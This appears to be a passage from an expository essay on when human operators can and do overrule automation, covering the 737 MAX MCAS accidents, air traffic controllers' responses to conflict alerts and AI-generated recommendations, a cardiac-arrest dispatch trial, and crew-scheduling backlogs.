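As a remedy, regulators ordered airlines to restore the previous version, L103+, before the next passenger flight. This gave pilots no new control. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that the work would take three hours per aircraft for about 550 American aircraft. Worldwide, about 6,000 aircraft might have needed the change, and by December 1 fewer than 100 still needed it, according to a second statement from Airbus (2025). In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026) kept the ban on L104 for these aircraft but also accepted approved versions besides L103+.

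According to the European directive, the matter was urgent because the fault could, in the worst case, move the elevators far enough to exceed the strength of the airframe. A pilot can correct a dive, but no override will help once the elevator movement has broken the aircraft, so protection against the fault has to be in place before takeoff.

### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX has no Airbus-style hard limits. Its pilots move the elevators with a control column, through cables and hydraulics. They also trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that holds the elevators, until the aircraft keeps its attitude without any push or pull on the column. The stabilizer is much larger than the elevators, so if it is far enough out of position, a pilot cannot counteract it by pulling on the column.

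The MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trimmed the nose down. Most of what follows comes from the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. In the original version:

1. With the autopilot off and the flaps up, one angle-of-attack sensor reported a value above a threshold. MCAS did not check it against the sensor on the other side of the nose.
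2. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for up to about ten seconds, by as much as 2.5 degrees.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again if the sensor still gave a high reading.

MCAS acted unless the pilot overrode it, and with a broken sensor the pilot had to keep overriding it for as long as the flight lasted. The pilot also had to reverse each stabilizer movement completely. MCAS moved the stabilizer at a little over 0.25 degrees per second, while the thumb switches moved it at about 0.2 with the flaps up, so undoing 2.5 degrees took more than 12 seconds of steady pressure. A pilot who stopped after 10 seconds each time would leave half a degree uncorrected per cycle, or 2 degrees after four cycles.

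Pilots could not stop MCAS from trimming the nose down by pulling on the column. On earlier 737s, a firm pull cut off electric nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled that function for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling. To keep MCAS off, the crew had to use a pair of cutout switches between the pilots. On the previous generation of 737, one of these switches stopped only the automatic trim and left the pilots' thumb switches working. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both, so the crew also lost their own electric trim. They then had to trim by hand, turning a wheel beside the seat that was connected to the stabilizer by cables.

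### Three flights with the same fault

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali for Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, was active for the entire flight. The left-hand speed and altitude readings were also wrong. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to trim.

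After trimming back several times, the crew noticed that the aircraft was moving the stabilizer by itself. The captain set the cutout switches to cutout, then back to normal, and the trouble returned almost at once. The captain set them to cutout again, and the crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight. Switching back let the crew identify the cause, even though nobody on board had heard of MCAS. A third pilot was in the cockpit, which may have made it easier to assess the problem despite the alarms.

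After landing, the captain reported the speed, altitude and feel-pressure warnings to an engineer. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), a summary of the Indonesian investigation, describes the defect entry as incomplete. It did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn that using the switches was the one action that had worked.

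That crew took off the next morning as Lion Air Flight 610, with the same sensor error. They countered the first two MCAS activations with the thumb switches, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This also stopped MCAS, which does not operate with the flaps out, though the crew apparently did not realise it. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS resumed and trimmed the aircraft nose-down more than 20 times over the next six minutes.

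The captain kept trimming back, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. By the time of the crash, which killed all 189 people on board, the first officer was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, according to *Lion Air Flight 610*, an online account of the accident. US certification rules allow for up to 75 pounds for a brief pull with both hands and 10 pounds for a sustained one.

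Nine days later, the FAA ordered an addition to the MAX flight manual that described the repeated nose-down trim and instructed crews to use the cutout switches and leave them in cutout for the rest of the flight. Those instructions were in force when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Shortly after liftoff, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one, and the stick shaker started.

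MCAS first moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. A unit is roughly a degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down. The captain only partly corrected this. MCAS then moved the stabilizer to 0.4, and the captain trimmed it back to 2.3. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, because the next automatic command did not move the stabilizer. They had stopped MCAS within about a minute of its first movement, but the aircraft was still more than 2 degrees out of trim.

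Both pilots had to pull to hold the nose up. The engines were still at takeoff power, and the aircraft was accelerating past 340 knots, its maximum operating speed. The first officer tried the hand wheel and reported that it was not working. The load on a stabilizer grows with the square of the speed, so it is about 1.85 times as great at 340 knots as at 250. Pulling on the column adds to the load, because the raised elevators press the stabilizer in the direction that resists the wheel. Manuals for early 737s described a technique in which pilots briefly let the nose drop to relieve the load, turned the wheel, and pulled up again. But this maneuver loses height, and the Ethiopian crew were only a few thousand feet above the ground.

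About half a minute before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the thumb switches. These could have had an effect only if the crew had restored electric power to the trim. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

Lion Air's pilots did not know which control would stop the system. The Ethiopian pilots used the cutout switches but then could not turn the trim wheel by hand. The crew from Bali used the same switches successfully, but they were flying more slowly and their own trimming had undone more of the system's earlier movement. Three flights are too few to separate the effects of speed, trim, knowledge and the extra pilot, but they show that having a cutout switch was not enough.

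### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

Before certification, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". According to Bellamy's (2019) account of the Indonesian report, this rating meant that Boeing did not have to analyse the failure in more depth. The rating rested on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, relieve the column force by trimming immediately, and use the cutout switches if the unwanted trimming continued.

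A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. At a quarter of a degree per second, the stabilizer moves about 1 degree in that time, and the pull needed on the column is still manageable. After ten seconds it has moved the full 2.5 degrees. The committee also found that in 2012, while MCAS was still in development, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

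The NTSB mainly criticized how Boeing tested the assumption. To simulate the failure, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would and watched how pilots reacted. The pilots felt the column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn, but got no stick shaker and no warnings about speed or altitude. On the real flights, a single bad sensor set off all of these, and the crews had to identify the trim problem among them. None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed.

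The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alarm that could accompany such a failure, and that the FAA extend this requirement to other American airliners. It also asked for cockpit systems that point pilots to the most urgent action. The Indonesian findings go further. According to the text reproduced by AirInsight, it is inappropriate to rely on crews to carry out the memorised procedure.

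Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew could have done. The Ethiopian investigators blamed the repeated MCAS commands and called the system "unrecoverable", according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by using more electric trim and reducing thrust. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* also faulted the Ethiopian investigators for saying too little about the pilots' behavior.

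The thumb switches worked until the crew cut them off, and the crew from Bali recovered from a similar fault, so "unrecoverable" is too strong. But the NTSB is describing what a crew could have done with a correct diagnosis, and its earlier report explains why that diagnosis was so hard. A crew that cut out the trim before trying to correct it would have been following the most emphatic part of the FAA's instructions.

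### What the MAX redesign changed

The three flights suggest that a pilot needs four things to overrule an aircraft: a control they know about, a force they can manage, a system that stays off, and an aircraft they can still fly afterwards. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 after changes related to all four.

| What the pilot needs | Original MAX | Redesigned MAX |
|---|---|---|
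| A known control | Pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS | Training covers MCAS and includes a simulator session |
| A manageable force | Repeated trimming could overwhelm the column | The column alone can always counter MCAS |
| A system that stays off | MCAS restarted after five seconds | It acts once per high-angle event, and shuts down for the flight if the sensors disagree |
| A flyable aircraft | Cutout could leave a large trim error and a jammed-feeling wheel | Smaller trim errors, and a checklist that corrects the trim before cutout |

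The three main software changes correspond to safety issues the FAA (2022) listed in its review of the aircraft: the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of trim MCAS could apply. The redesigned software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. In both accidents, the false reading put the sensors further apart than that many seconds before the flaps came up, so MCAS would not have acted under the redesigned software.

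Comparing sensors does not help if both fail in the same way, as two did on Lufthansa 1829. The MAX has only two, so if both froze at the same high angle, the software would not detect the fault. MCAS could then still trim the nose down without cause, but the other changes would limit it to doing so once and let the pilot hold the nose up with the column.

Boeing did not change the hand wheel or separate the cutout switches again, so stopping the automatic trim still disables the pilots' thumb switches. The FAA addressed this through the checklist, which now includes an instruction to reduce the column force with electric trim before using the cutout switches. It also includes notes that slowing down makes the wheel easier to turn and that both pilots can turn it together. These instructions address what went wrong on Ethiopian 302, but they rely on crews remembering the order of the steps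 during an emergency.

A failed sensor can still set off a false stick shaker, and the original MAX cockpit had no switch meant to silence it. When European regulators cleared the aircraft in January 2021, they let crews stop the shaking by pulling a circuit breaker, but the FAA did not. In December 2022 the US Congress required Boeing to fit the MAX fleet with a proper way to shut off false stall warnings and an additional, calculated measure of angle of attack. The deadline for existing aircraft was set at three years after certification of the MAX 10, the largest model.

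## How controllers and emergency call-takers judge a recommendation

The 737 MAX crews had to work out what the aircraft was doing before they could use any switch effectively. A controller can refuse a suggested turn with a keystroke, and the system does not counteract the refusal, but it is hard to know whether to refuse.

### What the operator has to know

Suppose software suggests turning an airliner ten degrees right to pass behind another. To reject that advice well, the controller needs to know what data the software used, what it left out, and whether a better option exists.

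The system uses a flight plan, a wind forecast and radar positions that may be several seconds old. If a controller has just cleared one aircraft to a new level but nobody has entered the change, the predicted conflict may not be real.

The software often leaves out the controller's own plan, which gives the controller a real advantage over it. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. The controller may be deliberately holding back an instruction to keep options open, waiting for a pilot to read back an earlier one, or still negotiating a handover with the next sector.

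The third condition is easy to forget. A controller who declines the turn has to do something else, which may be worse than the turn. Finding another option can take as long as solving the problem from scratch, which uses up the time the recommendation was supposed to save.

Software can help by checking the controller's alternative. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes an algorithm that found conflict-free paths through a Dutch sector in an average of 3.2 milliseconds, fast enough to check alternatives as the controller proposes them. But if the same software made the original suggestion, an error such as a wrong wind forecast may affect both the suggestion and the check.

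### Over-reliance and distrust

Over-reliance means giving a machine's advice more weight than it deserves, which leads to missed overrides, while distrust means giving it too little, which leads to mistaken ones. Reducing one error can easily increase the other.

The acceptance rate, which many studies report, cannot distinguish them. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and four controllers respond differently.

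| Controller's habit | Accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every case correctly | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts four in five at random | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The first two controllers look identical in a log of acceptances, although one makes no errors and the other makes 32. The controller who rejects recommendations at random also makes more errors than the one who accepts everything. Rejecting recommendations improves the outcome only if most of the rejected ones are wrong.

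A controller can mistakenly dismiss a conflict detector's alerts as probably false, yet also mistakenly assume there is no conflict when it gives no alert. Researchers often call responding to an alarm "compliance" and trusting the absence of one "reliance".

### Conflicts that the software misses

Experimenters can study over-reliance directly only by making the machine fail. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would share responsibility for separation. In the first experiment, a reliable conflict detector improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the second, the detector was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

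Despite this result, an imperfect detector can still be better than none. Suppose, with invented figures, that controllers working alone find 90% of conflicts. With a detector, they find 99% of the conflicts it flags but only 60% of those it misses. They then find more conflicts overall as long as the detector flags more than about 77% of them. But they would still do worse than they would alone on the conflicts the detector misses, where they have to rely on their own judgement.

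Something similar may have happened in real traffic. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tried to explain why aircraft over Sweden came too close together in 2011 and 2012 although the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggested that looking at the tool's potential conflicts leaves controllers less time to scan the radar for others.

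On that account, the controllers may have been checking the tool's output conscientiously, not trusting it blindly, and had less attention left for everything else. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

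The controller's right to reject a recommendation also gives no protection when the system fails to detect a conflict, because the system then makes no recommendation.

### Whether false alarms teach controllers to ignore true ones

A detector that misses few conflicts will usually raise more false alarms. The common fear is a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms respond to true ones late or not at all.

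*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), by Christopher Wickens and colleagues, used aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts at US en route centers to determine which alerts were true and how controllers responded. About 45% were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at those centers responded more slowly.

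Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded, so someone counting responses might wrongly take an unanswered alert for neglect. Controllers could also safely ignore false alerts because they had the radar picture and usually knew about the situation already.

The study compared working centers and did not assign false-alarm rates at random, so centers with many false alerts may have differed in other ways. A modest delay could also be hard to detect in fewer than 500 alerts. The study is still good evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect among people who can check the alarm for themselves. It is much weaker evidence about operators without a second source, such as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

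The exceptions in the data fit this reading. When the paths of two aircraft were hard to picture, controllers depended more on the system to find the conflict but complied less with its alerts. Wickens and colleagues thought designers might improve the alerting software for those flight paths, but saw no need to overhaul it in general.

### The Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial

Emergency call-takers have less information than controllers to check an alarm against. They cannot see the patient, and a frightened caller may describe the gasps of a cardiac arrest as breathing. A call-taker who recognises the arrest can coach the caller through chest compressions until the ambulance arrives.

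Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues ran a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service to test whether software could help call-takers recognise cardiac arrests. They published the results in 2021 as *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*. The software analysed calls and flagged suspected cardiac arrests. In an earlier test on recorded calls, it had recognised 84% of cardiac arrests, compared with about 73% for the call-takers.

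The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019 and covered 169,049 calls. Whenever the program identified a possible cardiac arrest, the system randomly either showed the call-taker an alert or showed nothing.

| | Alert shown | Alert withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the program flagged | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the call-taker recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

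The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval runs from 2 points worse with the alert to 7 points better, so the trial rules out a large improvement in recognition but not a small one.

Call-takers failed to recognise 22 arrests after the program had alerted them. They may have considered the alert and wrongly overridden it in some of these calls and missed it in others, but the totals do not show how many of each there were. The 296 recognised arrests also do not show that call-takers followed the alert, since they would have recognised many of those arrests without it.

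Only about one in eight flagged calls was a cardiac arrest, because arrests are rare among emergency calls. If 6 in 1,000 calls are arrests, a program that catches 85% of them and wrongly flags 2.6% of the other calls will produce about 5 correct alerts and 26 false ones. A call-taker who dismissed every alert would be right most of the time, but patients would die as a result.

It can make sense to act on an alert that is probably false, as with the dispatcher's detour around a possible storm. Asking again whether the patient is breathing normally takes seconds, while missing a cardiac arrest can be fatal. The answer also gives the call-taker evidence of their own before they decide whether to believe the program or overrule it.

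The effect may have been small simply because the alerts had little to add, rather than because call-takers distrusted them. Call-takers had recognised 304 of the 336 flagged arrests without any alert, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 32. An assistant helps most when it makes different mistakes from the person it assists, even if it is no more accurate overall.

Speech recognition has improved enormously since 2019, so the trial is out of date as a test of the technology, but its findings about people are probably less dated. A program that outperforms call-takers on recorded calls may add little when it advises them on live ones, so its accuracy alone is not enough to predict how much it will help.

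### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

A patient either is or is not in cardiac arrest, but a controller can usually separate two converging aircraft in several safe ways. Either aircraft can turn left or right, or one of them can climb. A controller may therefore reject a safe recommendation because they would have chosen a different solution.

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports an experiment with 16 professional controllers, part of a project called MUFASA. The controllers first solved traffic conflicts by themselves. Later they received recommendations in disguised versions of the same situations. Some of the recommendations were replays of their own solutions, which they believed came from a machine. They accepted the replays more often than solutions that did not match their own, agreed with them more and responded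 to them faster.

According to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays (23.8%). The replayed solutions were ones they had used themselves, so poor machine performance cannot explain the rejections.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran further simulations with 14 controllers to examine three possible causes: controllers might solve the same problem differently from one day to the next, they might be biased against advice from a machine, or the display might present the solution badly. Later evidence supports the first as at least a partial explanation. In the EU's MAHALO project, controllers solved each of six conflicts six times. A few were highly consistent, but most varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much space they left.

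A controller who rejects a quarter of a program's suggestions may therefore be no more sceptical of it than of their own past work. The experiment also gives a rough ceiling for personalised advice, since these controllers would have accepted only about 76% of the suggestions from a program that imitated them perfectly.

The evidence that matching advice is more acceptable is mixed. In *Automation transparency and personalized decision support*, nine trainee controllers accepted matching solutions more often than others, by about as much as in earlier studies, but the effect was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to confirm or refute the earlier result.

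In *Tipping point* (2012), Marek Bekier and colleagues surveyed air traffic controllers about their acceptance of whole systems with increasing degrees of automation. Support dropped sharply, rather than gradually, once the tool took over the decision instead of helping the controller make it. The survey measured attitudes, and controllers who object to a system on a questionnaire may still use it when traffic is heavy. But the result suggests that a better algorithm would not by itself win their acceptance, because part of the objection is to who decides.

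### Matching a controller's style and explaining the advice

The MAHALO project tried to make advice easier to accept by fitting it to the controller and explaining it. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports a study of 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom were included in the analysis. Each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand, then returned four to six weeks later to work with a program that recommended turns.

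The advice came from a model of the individual controller, a model of the whole group, or an optimiser that took no account of anyone's preferences. Each kind of advice appeared with three levels of explanation. The lowest showed only the new heading, drawn as a line. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the highest also gave a written reason, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

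The results contradicted each other. One measure was how far controllers changed the separation that the program had aimed for. These are the averages for the same conflict in both countries, in nautical miles:

| Trial | Personal advice | Group advice | Optimised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

Italian controllers changed the optimised advice least and Swedish controllers changed it most, but the optimiser gave different advice in the two trials. In Italy, its target gap in this conflict was 6.6 miles, and it gave its advice early. In Sweden, its target gap was 10.7 miles, about twice the usual minimum, and it gave its advice later than most of the personal models did.

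The personal models were also weak. The researchers had too little data to train a model for each controller, so they built each one from patterns in that controller's six solutions to the same conflict. If a controller solved it in several different ways, it is unclear what advice in their style would be. MAHALO is therefore a poor test of whether good personalisation works, although it shows how hard it is to personalise well.

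Preferred separation was a better guide. The researchers divided the controllers by how close their usual spacing was to the optimiser's target. In the second Italian scenario, with the full explanation, the closer half typically left the advised separation unchanged, while the farther half changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. The individual figures need caution because the researchers made this split after noticing a pattern in the data and tested many such comparisons.

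More explanation had no significant overall effect on controllers' responses, which tended, if anything, to be less favourable. Westin and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the explanation showed the program's target separation, so controllers who preferred a different distance could see that they disagreed.

An explanation that doesn't increase acceptance has failed only if that was its purpose. An explanation that helps people judge advice should make them accept good advice more often and bad advice less often, and these effects can cancel out in the average acceptance rate. MAHALO could not show whether this happened, because it varied how well the advice matched the controller's preferences and did not deliberately include unsafe advice.

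The two trials also gave controllers different options. In Sweden they could reject the advice and move the other aircraft instead. In Italy there was no reject button, so they had to move the aircraft the program had chosen, though they could change the turn or replace it with a climb or descent. Controllers who disagreed with the choice of aircraft could show this only by changing the advice in some other way.

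CORDIS, the EU's research results service, reports in *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* that the controllers were open to using the system but less willing to act on its output without inspecting it first. A good supervisor should make that check, but it takes time on every recommendation, including the correct ones.

### Support before the recommendation

An operator who checks a finished recommendation reasons backwards, from the answer to the facts that might justify it. They may look for reasons to accept the option on the screen and never consider the others. A different kind of tool helps operators keep track of the situation beforehand, so that they already have a view when they have to decide.

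Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared the two approaches with 32 professional pilots who had to choose where to divert in a series of emergencies. The pilots used four versions of a program:

- one that recommended up to three airports once an emergency began
- one that pointed out possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight, but never recommended one
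- one that did both
- one that only displayed the information, without AI

Continuous support helped pilots reason forwards from the situation and consider things beyond the program's limits. Combining it with recommendations also led to faster decisions, as the researchers had expected. This was probably because pilots had already done much of their thinking before the emergency and could quickly see whether a recommendation made sense.

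However, Zhang and colleagues found that interruptions to the support could disrupt this forward reasoning. Many pilots said they wanted such a tool to help them gather information quickly, more than to give a recommendation. The result also does not carry over to a TCAS command, because a diversion allows minutes of preparation, while a TCAS command leaves the pilot no time to reason in either direction.

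Since 2024, air traffic controllers at the Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-western Europe, have had a display built on a similar idea. LORD (Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display) marks the headings that would cause a conflict. The controller chooses among the remaining headings rather than accepting or rejecting a single recommendation, and can see at a glance whether other options exist.

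Zou and colleagues point out that displays of this kind help controllers find safe solutions, but often not the most efficient ones. An airline that wants the shortest route may prefer an optimiser, and the controller would then have to judge a finished answer again.

### AI agents marked as trainee controllers

A controller who supervises an AI agent needs to know how good it is. Most tools that tactical controllers use today predict conflicts without proposing solutions. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing agents that issue the instructions themselves.

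In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), NATS instructors marked two AI air traffic control agents against the company's Basic course, an early stage of training for a controller's licence. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient paths. Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. The table shows whether the assessor found each agent good enough in four areas.

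| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hawk kept the aircraft apart but failed on safety. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six cases in which Hawk had not ensured separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responds slowly, the wind changes or the controller says nothing more. An agent that relies on issuing another instruction in time does not meet this standard, even if it avoids every conflict in an exercise.

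This makes Hawk harder to supervise. A controller would have to notice a missing safety margin while the radar still showed the aircraft well apart. Once the problem was obvious on the screen, much of the time for an override would be gone.

The instructors' standard is partly a matter of judgement. In a check, at least seven instructors marked each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 means they ranked the runs identically. They were no less consistent when marking agents than when marking trainees.

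The people in these tests were examiners, and no controller worked alongside an agent and tried to catch its errors. The tests also left out radio communication and human factors, and the Basic course is much simpler than real traffic. Neither Hawk nor Falcon is a modern learned model, so the marks are weak evidence of how the most capable AI systems of 2026 would do.

Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, addresses both the safety margin and the need to understand the advice. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how it chooses from a library of standard tactics and simulates each plan before using it. The simulations include changes in the wind, slow responses from pilots and 15 minutes without further instructions. A controller could see why Mallard chose an instruction by tracing it to the conflict and the tactic behind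 it.

British controllers who walked through examples of Mallard's reasoning found it similar to their own, and Mallard resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios. Familiar reasoning may be easier to check, but controllers may also be more likely to accept it without checking. To find out which, researchers would have to give controllers plausible plans containing errors and count how many errors they caught.

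### What expert controllers would hand over

Controllers could avoid some of these judgements by keeping the most consequential decisions for themselves. Veyrié and colleagues, from French research institutions and the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, held three workshops on a digital assistant called CODA with eight controllers, all instructors with more than 15 years' experience. Depending on which of its three modes is in use, CODA only informs the controller, offers to take over a task and waits for consent, or takes over unless the controller vetoes it.

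In every mode, the controller handles the tasks that keep aircraft apart. CODA may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to separate two aircraft. It may handle routine tasks, such as a transponder code change, as long as nothing unusual is happening. The controllers stressed that even a routine task can become critical in heavy traffic.

The project limited itself to non-critical tasks from the start, so the workshops never gave controllers a fair chance to accept more. This therefore doesn't show that controllers would reject delegating separation if they had a free choice. Their own input was mostly about how delegation should work within the project's limits.

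The controllers were most definite about the veto. Two who reviewed the final prototype thought its five-second veto window was "much too short" and said ten seconds would be better and fifteen better still. Speaking one instruction over the radio takes about five seconds, so a controller in mid-sentence could miss the whole window. The controllers also wanted to be able to take back a task at any time before CODA started it.

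The controllers wanted five or six minutes' notice of mode changes and a way to tell which changes on the radar screen CODA had made. A short reason at the moment of delegation was enough, with more detail available on request, and they did not want constant explanations.

These preferences come from a small group, and the workshops did not measure whether a longer veto or a clearer display would help controllers catch errors. One of their comments explains much of the limit they would accept: "You don't want to lose time by checking." A controller can check a transponder code at a glance and correct it later, but checking a plan to separate several aircraft may take as long as making one, and by then it may be too late to change it.

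## Crew scheduling: when there are too many decisions to make by hand

A controller who distrusts a computer's plan for a few aircraft can usually work out another. A crew scheduler at a large airline may have hundreds of broken assignments after a storm, and fixing one can break two more. Schedulers may reject the software's proposals where their airline allows it, but they then have to solve those problems by hand, and there may not be enough schedulers to do that.

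### How the software builds a schedule

Airlines usually plan crews in two stages. In the first, the software strings flights together into pairings without considering who will fly them. A pairing is a sequence of flights that starts and ends at a crew's home base and typically lasts one to four days. Each pairing must comply with the union contract and the legal limits on duty and rest. A large fleet can have billions of legal pairings, so instead of listing them all, the software generates new ones as it searches and keeps those that could lower the total cost.

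It then chooses the cheapest set of pairings in which every flight appears exactly once:

minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ, subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ = 1 for every flight *i*, with every xⱼ equal to 0 or 1

Here cⱼ is the cost of pairing *j*, xⱼ is 1 if the airline uses that pairing and 0 otherwise, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if pairing *j* contains flight *i* and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians call this set partitioning, because the chosen pairings divide up the flights with no gaps or overlaps. If "= 1" becomes "≥ 1", two crews may be on the same flight, with one travelling as passengers to reach its next job, which airlines call deadheading.

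A scheduler can easily misjudge the result. Suppose an airline has six flights, one each way between each pair of three cities, and five possible pairings.

| Pairing | Route | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | Denver–Chicago–Phoenix–Denver | 10 |
| B | Denver–Phoenix–Chicago–Denver | 10 |
| C | Denver–Chicago–Denver | 6 |
| D | Denver–Phoenix–Denver | 6 |
| E | Chicago–Phoenix–Chicago | 9 |

The software chooses A and B, which cover all six flights at a total cost of 20. A scheduler might want to replace A with C, which costs less per flight, without seeing that A makes B possible. But C already includes the flight from Chicago to Denver, so B no longer fits, and the only way to cover all six flights is with C, D and E, at a total cost of 21.

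The scheduler may still have a good reason to prefer the more expensive plan. If snow closes Chicago, crew A cannot leave Denver, so the flight from Phoenix to Denver has no crew, while crew B flies to Phoenix and gets stuck there. Someone then has to notice that crew B can operate crew A's flight back to Denver. Under the more expensive plan, the Denver–Phoenix pairing runs as usual without anyone intervening. That plan costs the airline 5% more, so software that counts only planned cost will never choose it.

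In the second stage, the airline assigns the pairings to named people, each with their own leave, training, qualifications and hours already worked.

### How one change breaks others

After a disruption, the software solves a version of the same problem partway through the schedule. It starts from where each crew member is and how long they have worked, builds legal options for the rest of their schedule, and chooses one for each person. If no legal combination covers every flight, it may leave a flight without a crew, at a high penalty.

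Reassigning crew by hand is difficult even for one flight. Suppose a 6 p.m. flight from Chicago to Phoenix has no captain. The scheduler finds one who has just landed in Chicago, can legally work another flight, and is due to fly to Denver at 7 the next morning. The captain takes the evening flight and goes off duty in Phoenix at 10 p.m. The Denver flight now has no captain, because the first captain is in Phoenix and US rules require ten hours of rest, which rules out starting work before 8 a.m. The scheduler can assign a reserve captain to the Denver flight, but then has no reserve for the afternoon. If the first captain's pairing had two more days to run, the scheduler also has to cover those flights.

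Software can follow such chains much faster than a person can. In *A New Era for Crew Recovery at Continental Airlines* (2003), Gang Yu and colleagues described a program that searched for the best repair across the whole crew network. They estimated that it saved Continental about $40 million during major disruptions in 2001. That estimate came from people involved in building and using the program, but the paper shows that crew recovery software was already handling large disruptions two decades ago.

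### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose that program is unavailable and 1,200 crew members need new assignments. In this invented example, an airline has 40 schedulers who each handle five cases an hour, or 200 in total, while 150 new cases arrive every hour. The time they need is:

hours to clear = backlog ÷ (cases cleared per hour − new cases per hour)

The schedulers gain only 50 cases an hour, so they need 24 hours, and small changes make a large difference.

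| Situation | Cleared per hour | New per hour | Hours to clear 1,200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 200 | 150 | 24 |
| New cases rise to 190 | 200 | 190 | 120 |
| New cases rise to 200 | 200 | 200 | Never |
| Ten more schedulers | 250 | 150 | 12 |
| Three more minutes on each case | 160 | 150 | 120 |
| Flight cuts reduce new cases to 50 | 200 | 50 | 8 |

Careful thought is expensive here. If the schedulers spend 15 minutes on each case instead of 12, they need five days instead of one.

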